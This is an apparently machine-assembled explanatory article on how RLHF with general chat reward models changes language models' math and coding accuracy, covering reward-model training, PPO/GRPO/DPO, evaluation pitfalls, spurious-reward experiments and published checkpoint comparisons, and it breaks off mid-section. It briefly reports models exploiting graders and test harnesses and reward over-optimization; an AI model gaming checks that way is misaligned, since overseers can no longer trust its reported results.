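# How RLHF with general chat reward models changes the math and coding accuracy of language models

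## How a chat reward model trains an assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. Most chat assistants since then have been trained with some version of RLHF.

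Developers adopted RLHF to make assistants more helpful, not to make them better at mathematics or programming. A model uses the same parameters to write a polite reply, solve an equation and write a function. RLHF changes these parameters, so the model's accuracy in math and coding can rise or fall during training, even if no one intended it to.

### From base model to preference pairs

Training an assistant starts with a base model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model can often solve a problem when the text around it looks like the start of a worked solution, but it does not reliably respond to requests. Developers therefore train it to reproduce good example answers to a set of prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and RLHF usually starts from the resulting saved model, the SFT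 checkpoint.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for a fine-tuning set of roughly 13,000 prompts. For a set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt from best to worst. Every two answers in a ranking make one preference pair, so a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

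In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, the researcher Nathan Lambert gives a typical pair of answers to a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The preferred answer describes how air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones, while the rejected one only vaguely mentions light and physics. Other comparisons have no right answer, as when Lambert asks in *Lecture 8* which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. Comparisons suit such cases because, as Lambert explains in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nobody can write down a precise loss function for what people want from an answer.

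A general chat reward model learns mainly from everyday assistant conversations, with no access to tests or answer keys. In the InstructGPT data, 45.6% of the prompts for the reward model asked for generated text, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% were brainstorming and 8.4% were chat. The categories do not include mathematics or programming, and Ouyang and colleagues describe instructions about code as very rare in the fine-tuning data.

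### The reward model and the Bradley-Terry loss

The reward model is a language model, often a copy of the SFT checkpoint. Engineers replace its last layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with a layer that outputs one number. The model takes the prompt and the whole answer as input and outputs that number as a score.

To fit the scores to the preference pairs, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another:

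$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer ("w" for winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one. The score of an answer is $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss

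$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average and $D$ is the collection of preference pairs. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the model assigns the human choice a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13. With equal scores the loss is 0.69, and if the rejected answer leads by 2 points it is 2.13.

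The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. A high score is therefore an estimate that labelers would prefer the answer to others for the same prompt, not evidence that it is correct or even good in absolute terms. These estimates are rough. When Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into groups, the reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers whose comparisons were in the training data, and 69.6% of those made by a held-out group. The training labelers agreed with one another in 72.6% of cases.

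### The objective

In the last stage the language model being trained takes the name *policy*, the usual term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions. The loop is short: draw a prompt, let the policy write an answer, score the answer with the reward model, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximize is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

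The policy is $\pi$, and $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to each possible answer to prompt $x$. $D$ is now the set of training prompts. The first term is the average score that the fixed reward model gives to the policy's own answers. The second term is the KL penalty, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen model that is usually the SFT checkpoint. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly that distance is penalized.

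KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. With the definition in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applied to answers, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

which is zero when the two models behave identically. Suppose the reference model gives an answer a probability of 1% and the policy has raised that to 4%. The logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty takes about 0.14 off that answer's score. Developers want the penalty because the reward model learned from answers that resembled the SFT checkpoint's, and its scores become less trustworthy as the policy drifts away from them.

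### PPO, GRPO and DPO

PPO and GRPO are two algorithms for maximizing this objective. Both estimate each answer's advantage, which is how much better or worse it scored than expected. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains another network, the critic, to predict the expected reward, and it clips each update so that a single batch cannot move the policy far. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the critic is typically as large as the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. GRPO became known through its use in mathematics, but it works with any numerical reward, including a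 chat reward model's score.

DPO (direct preference optimization) drops the sampling. As *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presents it, the policy trains directly on preference pairs with a classification loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

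This is the Bradley-Terry loss with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the reward, and $D$ is again a set of pairs. The pairs may come from people or from a reward model. To make pairs with a reward model, a developer samples several answers to each prompt, scores them, and keeps a high-scoring and a low-scoring one. The policy then learns to favor the answers the reward model scores higher, so these experiments are still evidence about chat reward models. They need the label "DPO", though, because basic DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, and the reward model never scores what the policy writes as it changes.

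### What the objective leaves out

Neither term of the objective measures correctness. The first rewards answers that the reward model predicts people will like, and the second penalizes distance from the reference model, whether or not the change improves the policy's mathematics. A chat reward model is trained to predict preferences from the text of a solution, without running the program or looking up the answer. It may still favor correct solutions, because it began as a language model with some mathematical knowledge and because labelers sometimes notice mistakes.

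The algebra makes the consequence exact. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey of these methods, give the relation between the reward and the policy that maximizes the objective. Applied to a correct solution $y^+$ and a wrong solution $y^-$ of the same problem, it becomes

$$\frac{\pi^*(y^+\mid x)}{\pi^*(y^-\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)}{\beta}\right)$$

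where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. Take a problem with just these two solutions, and let the reference model write the correct one 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward model that scores the correct solution 0.1 higher would lift that to 80%. One that scores the wrong solution 0.1 higher, perhaps because it reads more smoothly, would push it down to 36%. Equal scores would leave it at 60%.

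In practice, training stops well short of this optimum. Many training prompts also contain no mathematics, so math accuracy can change as a side effect of learning to chat, even if the reward model never scores a math solution.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) ties the score to correctness by computing it from a check, not from anyone's preferences. In mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a stored one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs a test suite. These checks can also reward bad solutions. A wrong argument can end in the right number, and Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, reports models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

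Suppose a policy trained with GRPO samples eight solutions to a hard problem and all eight are wrong. A verifiable reward gives each solution a zero, so every advantage is zero and the reward term doesn't change the policy. A chat reward model gives the solutions different scores, so the update makes the highest-scoring wrong solution more likely. If all eight are right, the verifiable reward again has no effect on the policy, while the chat reward model still shifts it toward the solutions whose presentation scores higher.

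### The benchmarks

Accuracy here means the share of benchmark problems that a model solves. Unless otherwise noted, it is reported as pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

| Measure | What one item looks like | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | A grade-school word problem. A made-up item of the kind: a baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, at $3 each; how much does she take in? | The final number matches (here 54) |
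| MATH | A high-school competition problem in a field such as algebra, geometry or number theory | The final expression, often a fraction or a root, matches |
| AIME | One of the 15 problems on a paper of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, much harder than most of MATH | The answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, matches |
| HumanEval | The first line of a Python function and a short description of what it should do; the model writes the rest | The function passes its unit tests |
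| LiveCodeBench | A recent programming-contest problem with its release date, so that evaluators can pick problems newer than a model's training data | The program passes hidden tests |
| Codeforces rating | No fixed item: the model attempts contest problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site | Evaluators estimate a rating on the scale the site uses for human contestants |

The mathematics benchmarks normally grade only the final answer, and the programming benchmarks grade only what the code does when it runs. The same checks can serve as verifiable rewards, so training on a verifiable reward optimizes almost the same quantity that the benchmark reports. Training on a chat reward model optimizes something else, so any change in benchmark accuracy is a side effect.

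### Alignment tax, over-optimization and the possible outcomes

An alignment tax is a loss of measured ability caused by preference training. Ouyang and colleagues used the term to describe results they saw while training InstructGPT. Its scores fell below GPT-3's on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage), and on French-to-English translation. None of these benchmarks tests math or programming, so the results show that preference training can lower scores, but not whether it lowers them on math and coding problems.

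Over-optimization is a stage of training, the one at which the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a stand-in for human judgment. A large "gold" reward model labeled 100,000 comparisons, smaller proxy reward models learned from those labels, and policies then trained against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then declined while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed the curve

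$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and at about 2.7 times that distance the whole gain is gone. Lambert separates this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimized policy earns high proxy scores on new prompts too; the trouble is in what the score measures.

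An alignment tax can occur without over-optimization. Labelers preferred the outputs of Ouyang and colleagues' models to GPT-3's, even those of the variant trained without a remedy for the benchmark losses, so quality as people judged it improved while some abilities declined. The gold score of Gao and colleagues also imitates human preference, so it need not peak when accuracy on mathematics or code does.

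Accuracy can therefore fall, hold or rise in any given run. Lambert reports that preference training in repeated loops or on abundant data can improve chat performance but lower math and coding accuracy. Lambert also reports that in Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, the preference stage, which used DPO, improved both math and coding over the SFT checkpoint. Unchanged accuracy is harder to interpret than a rise or fall, because newly solved problems can offset newly failed ones.

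## How to compare accuracy before and after training

In a before-and-after comparison, two checkpoints of one model are tested on the same problems and graded by the same rules. The difference in accuracy can be attributed to RLHF only if nothing else changed between the two measurements. In published comparisons, some detail of prompting or grading often differs too, and in documented cases such details changed scores by tens of points.

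### Choosing the "before" model

Developers usually publish a base model and a finished chat model, so these two are the easiest to compare. However, the difference between them combines the effects of SFT and RLHF. Suppose a base model solves 40% of a benchmark, the SFT checkpoint 55% and the chat model 50%. The chat model scores 10 points higher than the base model, even though RLHF lowered accuracy by 5 points.

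To isolate the effect of RLHF, compare accuracy at the checkpoints just before and just after it. The earlier one is usually the SFT checkpoint, but many pipelines have more stages. If DPO comes before PPO, the DPO checkpoint is the baseline for PPO. If training on verifiable math rewards follows RLHF, the released model is not a suitable "after" model, because the later training may have offset RLHF's effect.

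Picking the "after" checkpoint by its benchmark score also biases the result. A developer who saves 20 checkpoints during RLHF and reports the best one will see a gain even if true accuracy didn't change, because the highest of 20 noisy measurements lies above their average. Choosing the checkpoint by its score on a separate set of problems avoids this.

### Prompts and chat templates

Evaluators usually show a base model a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot), while a chat model normally gets the problem alone (zero-shot). Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) followed this practice for nearly 30 pairs of models in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, using the examples only to teach base models the answer format. Giving both models the same prompt would have put one at a disadvantage, but when the prompts differ, a change in accuracy may come partly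 from the prompts rather than the training. Evaluators can avoid this problem when they compare the checkpoints just before and after RLHF, because both have learned to follow instructions and can take the same zero-shot prompt.

Another source of error is the chat template, the fixed set of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the official template sharply lowered the scores of two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It also finds that reinforcement learning only raised the math model's accuracy to what it had scored without a template before training, so much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the template.

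Low starting scores of this kind are common. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the "before" scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning against official figures or standardized evaluations of the same models. In most of the papers, the reported scores were significantly too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than a properly evaluated starting model. The likely causes included answer formats, parsing, temperature, output limits and missing few-shot examples. Some of the checks compared zero-shot results with few-shot ones, which Chandak and colleagues concede is not fully fair.

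### Finding the answer in the text

An answer extractor is a program that searches a model's output for a pattern, such as text inside LaTeX's `\boxed{}` command, and compares what it finds with the correct answer. If training changes where a model writes its answer, measured accuracy can change even if the answers stay the same.

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how the method of extracting answers changes the apparent gain in released models trained with verifiable rewards. On one multiple-choice science question, the base model Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct option in a plain sentence, and the trained version gave the same option in a box. Across 500 such questions, the measured gain was 30.6 points when only boxed answers were extracted, but 9.8 points when both forms were extracted from the same outputs.

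Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average accuracy gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 when the same extractor, tolerant of different formats, was used on both models' answers. Format accounted for 82% of the reported gain, or 77% when independent language models extracted the answers instead. Format had almost no effect on GSM8K or MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, because both models already boxed nearly every answer there. It also had almost no effect for a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe.

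RLHF could cause the opposite error. If labelers like a conversational closing sentence, the policy may stop boxing its answers, and accuracy measured with a strict extractor will drop even if the answers are just as correct. This is easy to check by scoring the saved outputs of both models again with a more tolerant extractor.

### The ChatGPT code-fence case

Grading code raises the same problem. The best-known example began as a public argument about whether ChatGPT was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. It tested coding on the 50 newest "easy" problems from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises and an automatic judge. The researchers asked the models for code with no other text and submitted each output to the judge unedited.

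The judge accepted 52% of GPT-4's outputs in March and 10% in June. The June model had begun to wrap its programs in Markdown code fences, with three backticks and the word "python" above the code and three more backticks below it. A chat window displays fenced code in a tidy box, but to a Python interpreter the fence is a syntax error. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code, the result reversed:

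| Model and snapshot | Accepted as written | Accepted after removing other text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

The same GPT-4 outputs therefore show a fall of 42 points or a rise of 18, depending on a few characters around the code.

The second column of scores comes from a revised version of the paper. The first version counted only outputs that ran as written. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that it did not check whether the code was correct. They distinguish a model's capability from its behavior in response to a particular prompt. Fine-tuning changes behavior easily, so failure on one prompt is weak evidence that the model has lost a capability.

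Narayanan and Kapoor raised a similar objection to the math test. The first version asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* opened with the result that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March model almost always answered "prime" and the June model almost always answered "composite". In their interpretation, all the models were guessing, and only the usual guess had changed.

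The revised paper mixes 500 primes with 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The choice of numbers explains part of the disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who used composites without any factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and most composites in that range have a small factor that is easy to spot. The June model had also stopped writing out its reasoning, although the prompt asked for it, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, the two snapshots scored 59.6% and 51.0%.

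Outsiders do not know what OpenAI changed between the snapshots, so the case is not evidence about RLHF. It does show how much chat-style formatting can distort a coding score. The score for unedited outputs is a poor measure of programming ability, but it is still useful to a developer whose software runs the model's output directly, since that software would have broken in June.

### Token limits, temperature and number of attempts

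Every evaluation caps the length of an output. If a solution reaches the cap before its final answer, the grader marks it wrong, so the cap lowers accuracy more for the model that writes longer solutions. In another of Chen and colleagues' math tests, GPT-3.5's responses grew by more than 60% between snapshots, and some hit the cap before giving an answer. Lyu capped outputs at 2,048 tokens, and nearly all the outputs of one small base model reached that cap. Harmon and colleagues allowed most of their models 32,768 tokens, which was always enough.

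If 6% of outputs hit the output length cap after RLHF and none did before, the cap alone could explain a drop in accuracy of up to 6 percentage points. Evaluators can test this by rerunning those problems with a higher cap.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. If a model gives the right next token a probability of 60% and a wrong one 40%, sampling at temperature 1 picks the right token 60% of the time, and temperature 0.5 raises that to 69%. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, always picks it. RLHF tends to concentrate probability on fewer continuations, so a high temperature usually hurts accuracy more before training than after. If a gain disappears when both models decode greedily, RLHF mainly reduced randomness, which a lower temperature would have done without training.

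The number of attempts has to match as well. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurring pattern in which papers report pass@k for the trained model but allow the baseline far fewer samples, so the trained model scores higher partly because it has more attempts. When Tu and colleagues reran published models on AIME 2024 with standardized settings, the results differed from the reported ones by 7.87 points for STILL-3-1.5B and 6.14 points for Polaris-7B.

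### Contamination and ceilings

A benchmark is contaminated if its problems or answers were in a model's training data. Contamination can distort a before-and-after comparison even though both models share the same pretraining, because further training can make a model better at recalling what it has memorized.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable rewards, describes a test for memorization that gives a model 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asks it to complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. A gain on MATH-500 is therefore weaker evidence of improved mathematical ability for the Qwen model than for the Llama model. Using problems newer than the training data, such as recent ones from LiveCodeBench, is the best protection against memorization.

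A benchmark that the model solves about half the time before training leaves room for its accuracy to rise or fall. Strong current models solve nearly all of GSM8K and HumanEval, and a model that scores 97% can gain at most 3 points, however much it improves. On very hard benchmarks, models that differ in ability can get similarly low scores. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-2. Two checkpoints each solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same training with rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%.

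### How much of a difference is noise

HumanEval has 164 problems, so one problem is worth 0.6 points, and a rise from 70.1% to 71.3% means two more solved problems. To judge whether such a change would carry over to other problems of the same kind, treat the benchmark as a random sample of them. With $n$ problems, one answer to each and accuracy $p$, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

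At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 3.6 points for HumanEval and 8.4 points for one year's AIME, which has 30 problems across two papers.

Evaluators often sample many answers to each AIME problem, sometimes 64, and report the average. This removes only part of the error. Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of solving problem $i$, and $m$ the number of samples per problem. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{n\,m}$$

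The bar denotes an average over problems. The first term comes from the choice of problems and the second from the randomness of sampling, and only the second shrinks as $m$ grows. Suppose a model always solves 18 of the 30 problems, solves 6 half the time and never solves the remaining 6. Its accuracy is 70%. With one sample per problem the standard error is 8.4 points, and with 64 it is still 7.3. The extra samples give a very precise score for those 30 problems, but not a precise estimate of how the model would do on next year's exam.

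Comparing two models on separate sets of problems would make matters worse, because both errors count. A before-and-after comparison has the advantage that both models answer the same problems, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores. The paired standard error depends on the problems whose result changed. If $b$ is the share newly lost and $c$ the share newly gained, the change in accuracy is $c-b$, and

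$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (c-b)^2}{n}}$$

If a model solves 115 of the 164 HumanEval problems before RLHF and 105 after, its accuracy drops by 6.1 points. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is 5.2 points, so the drop could easily be chance. But if the per-problem results show that the model no longer solves 12 problems and newly solves 2, the paired standard error is 2.2 points. A split at least that uneven would occur only 1.3% of the time if losses and gains were equally likely. For a smaller drop, with 10 problems lost and 4 gained, the figure would be 18%, too high to rule out chance. A paper that reports only the two accuracies leaves out the counts of lost and gained problems needed for this calculation.

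### Counting lost and gained problems

Per-problem results also show changes that don't appear in the average. GPT-4's accuracy on Chen and colleagues' medical exam questions fell by less than 5 points between snapshots, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Harmon and colleagues call the share of problems that go from right to wrong *forgetting* and the share that go from wrong to right *backward transfer*. The change in accuracy is backward transfer minus forgetting.

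On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses add false losses and false gains. Harmon and colleagues correct for them by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. The share of problems expected to go from right to wrong by luck is then

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{(1-a_{\text{before}})(1-a_{\text{after}})}{k-1}$$

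where $a$ is accuracy. The expected share of lucky gains is the same. The correction subtracts this amount from both measures and sets any negative result to zero.

For example, let accuracy on a four-option test fall from 80% to 70%, with 14% of problems newly lost and 4% newly gained. Chance accounts for 0.2 × 0.3 / 3, or 2%, which leaves 12% forgetting and 2% backward transfer. (The paper's own example arrives at about 6% from a raw figure of 10% with the same accuracies, but its formula gives 8%.)

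Guessing hardly matters on benchmarks that are not multiple choice, such as AIME and HumanEval, but random sampling still causes false changes. A model that solves a problem half the time will be right on one attempt and wrong on the next in a quarter of cases, even with no training in between. In the AIME example above, the six uncertain problems would produce an average of 1.5 false losses and 1.5 false gains.

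Running the "before" model twice shows how much its answers change without further training. Chen and colleagues ran the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 twice each on a set of opinion questions. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of the questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot, whereas 27% of the answers changed between the snapshots.

After training, a model can fail a problem it used to solve even if it still has the knowledge to solve it. Harmon and colleagues read the outputs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which seemed to have forgotten a good deal across many subjects, and found that it mostly failed to follow the prompt and sometimes produced random multilingual text. Reading a sample of the newly failed answers is the quickest way to find such cases.

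### Random rewards as a control

Even a real gain in math accuracy after RLHF does not show that the reward model can recognize good mathematics. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and changed only the reward. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose with every reward they tried:

| What earned the reward | Change on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
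| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer among 64 samples | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip, regardless of the answer, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. But models from the Llama and OLMo families mostly showed no change or got worse when trained with uninformative rewards.

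Researchers disagree about the cause. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues point to the clipping step in GRPO, which can strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, even when rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code that it cannot run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included such code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training with spurious rewards.

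Memorization is another possible explanation for the gains, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) investigates it by examining the network's internals. Consistent with this explanation, the gains were much smaller on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models. Rewards that did not use correct answers changed accuracy there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both that clipping explains the gains and that contamination is necessary for them.

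Mao and colleagues also obtained gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic, where leaked test answers cannot fully explain them, and with OLMo-2 instead of Qwen. The gains varied widely between runs. In one group of 16, the best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

These experiments suggest a control for RLHF, which is to train a second copy of the "before" model with the same prompts, KL penalty and number of steps, but with the reward model's scores shuffled among the answers to each prompt. Shuffling preserves the spread of the scores but removes their connection to the answers. If accuracy rises 6 points in the real run and 5 in the shuffled run, the reward model's preferences explain about 1 point of the gain. If accuracy instead falls equally in both runs, that would suggest that the preferences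 did not cause the drop.

The control matters most when RLHF starts from a lightly trained model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained only marginally from the same kind of training. Shao and colleagues found that the accuracy of an SFT checkpoint of OLMo stayed roughly flat under spurious rewards.

### A checklist for published claims

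- Is the "before" model the checkpoint from which RLHF started, with no other training before the "after" model?
- Did the developer choose the "after" checkpoint without looking at its score on this benchmark?
- Did both models get a prompt and chat template that suit them, and does the "before" score agree with other measurements of the same model?
- How many outputs from each model had no readable answer, and does the result survive a more tolerant extractor or the removal of code fences?
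- How many outputs from each model hit the token limit?
- Did both models use the same temperature and the same number of attempts per problem?
- Does the change also appear on problems newer than the training data?
- Was the "before" score far enough from 0% and 100% to move either way?
- How many problems does the difference amount to, and what is the paired standard error?
- How many problems did the model newly lose and newly gain, compared with two runs of the "before" model?
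- If accuracy rose, did it rise in more than one model family, and by more than in a run with shuffled rewards?

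## What published base and chat checkpoints show

Some developers publish benchmark scores for a base model and the assistant made from it, while others publish scores after each stage of training. Stage-by-stage scores are stronger evidence because they separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of later training, but neither format isolates the effect of the chat reward model.

### GPT-4's exam scores

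In the best-known comparison, from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI tested the GPT-4 base model and the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of many school and professional exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the base model's capability.

Most of these exams don't test math, and none tests programming. On the 45 multiple-choice questions of AP Calculus BC, an exam that American high-school students take for university credit, the score fell from 66.7% to 57.8%, or from 30 correct answers to 26. Even if only four answers changed, all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The SAT Math score also fell, from 91.4% to 86.2%, but the GRE Quantitative score rose from 57.5% to 67.5%.

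OpenAI used the same kind of few-shot prompt for both models, which removes one common source of error. But the RLHF model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI gave no scores for the model after that stage and before RLHF. The table is therefore decent evidence that GPT-4's post-training as a whole changed exam performance little, but weak evidence about how RLHF affects mathematical accuracy.

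### The GPT-3.5 series

Two of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models appear at first to show an alignment tax. OpenAI made the instruction-following model text-davinci-002 from the base model code-davinci-002. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports GSM8K results for both, with the same worked examples in the prompt. The base model solved 63.1% of the problems and the instruction-following model solved 46.9%. Chance cannot explain a 16-point gap on a test of 1,319 problems.

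RLHF cannot explain it either. According to OpenAI's index of its models, text-davinci-002 was trained by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had given the top score. The next model, text-davinci-003, was the first in this series that OpenAI trained using PPO with a reward model. OpenAI described it only as an improvement on text-davinci-002, so differences between the two could also come from changes other than PPO.

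The available coding scores come from different laboratories. *CodeT* (2022) reports a HumanEval score of 47.0% for code-davinci-002, and the GPT-4 report gives 48.1% for "GPT-3.5" without naming the version. These scores show no loss of accuracy, but the prompts differed and OpenAI did not disclose how else the models' training differed.

### Llama 2 and Code Llama

Llama 2-Chat is a better example of training on general chat preferences. Meta fine-tuned it on example answers, then ran several rounds of RLHF using two reward models trained on more than a million human comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Meta published math and code scores for the base models in the Llama 2 paper (2023) and for the chat models a year later in the Llama 3 model card.

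The 70-billion-parameter base model solved 29.9% of HumanEval and the chat model solved 25.6%, a net loss of seven problems. MATH accuracy fell from 13.5% to 11.6%, while GSM8K accuracy barely changed, from 56.8% to 57.5%. The 7-billion-parameter model also dropped on HumanEval, from 12.8% to 7.9%, but its GSM8K score rose from 14.6% to 25.7%. The chat models had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and Meta's evaluation code had changed over the year between the base and chat measurements. A modest loss on code is therefore plausible, but its cause is unknown.

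Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on code, shows that coding accuracy can change by several points without reinforcement learning. Meta made the Instruct models by supervised fine-tuning on data from the Llama 2 chat project and on about 14,000 programming problems with solutions that had passed tests. HumanEval accuracy rose from 36.0% to 42.7% for the 13-billion-parameter model but fell from 48.8% to 41.5%, a loss of 12 problems, for the 34-billion one. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, both models improved by about 2 points. The 34-billion model's drop on HumanEval would have looked like an alignment tax if Meta had used RLHF.

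Closed developers now normally publish scores only for the finished assistant, so newer evidence comes mainly from developers who release their models' weights. Even their scores can be hard to compare. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives base-model scores on GSM8K, MATH and several collections of short programming tasks, but reports the finished assistants' scores on MATH-500, AIME, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces. Qwen3-32B scored 61.6% on MATH as a base model, with four solved examples in the prompt, and 97.2% on MATH-500 after all its training. Because the problems, prompts and amount of reasoning all differ, readers can infer very little about the effect of any one training stage from that gap.

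### Qwen3's last two stages

The same report contains a more useful table, with scores for Qwen3-32B after each of its last three stages. The model has a thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before it answers, and a non-thinking mode, in which it answers directly. Training ran in four stages:

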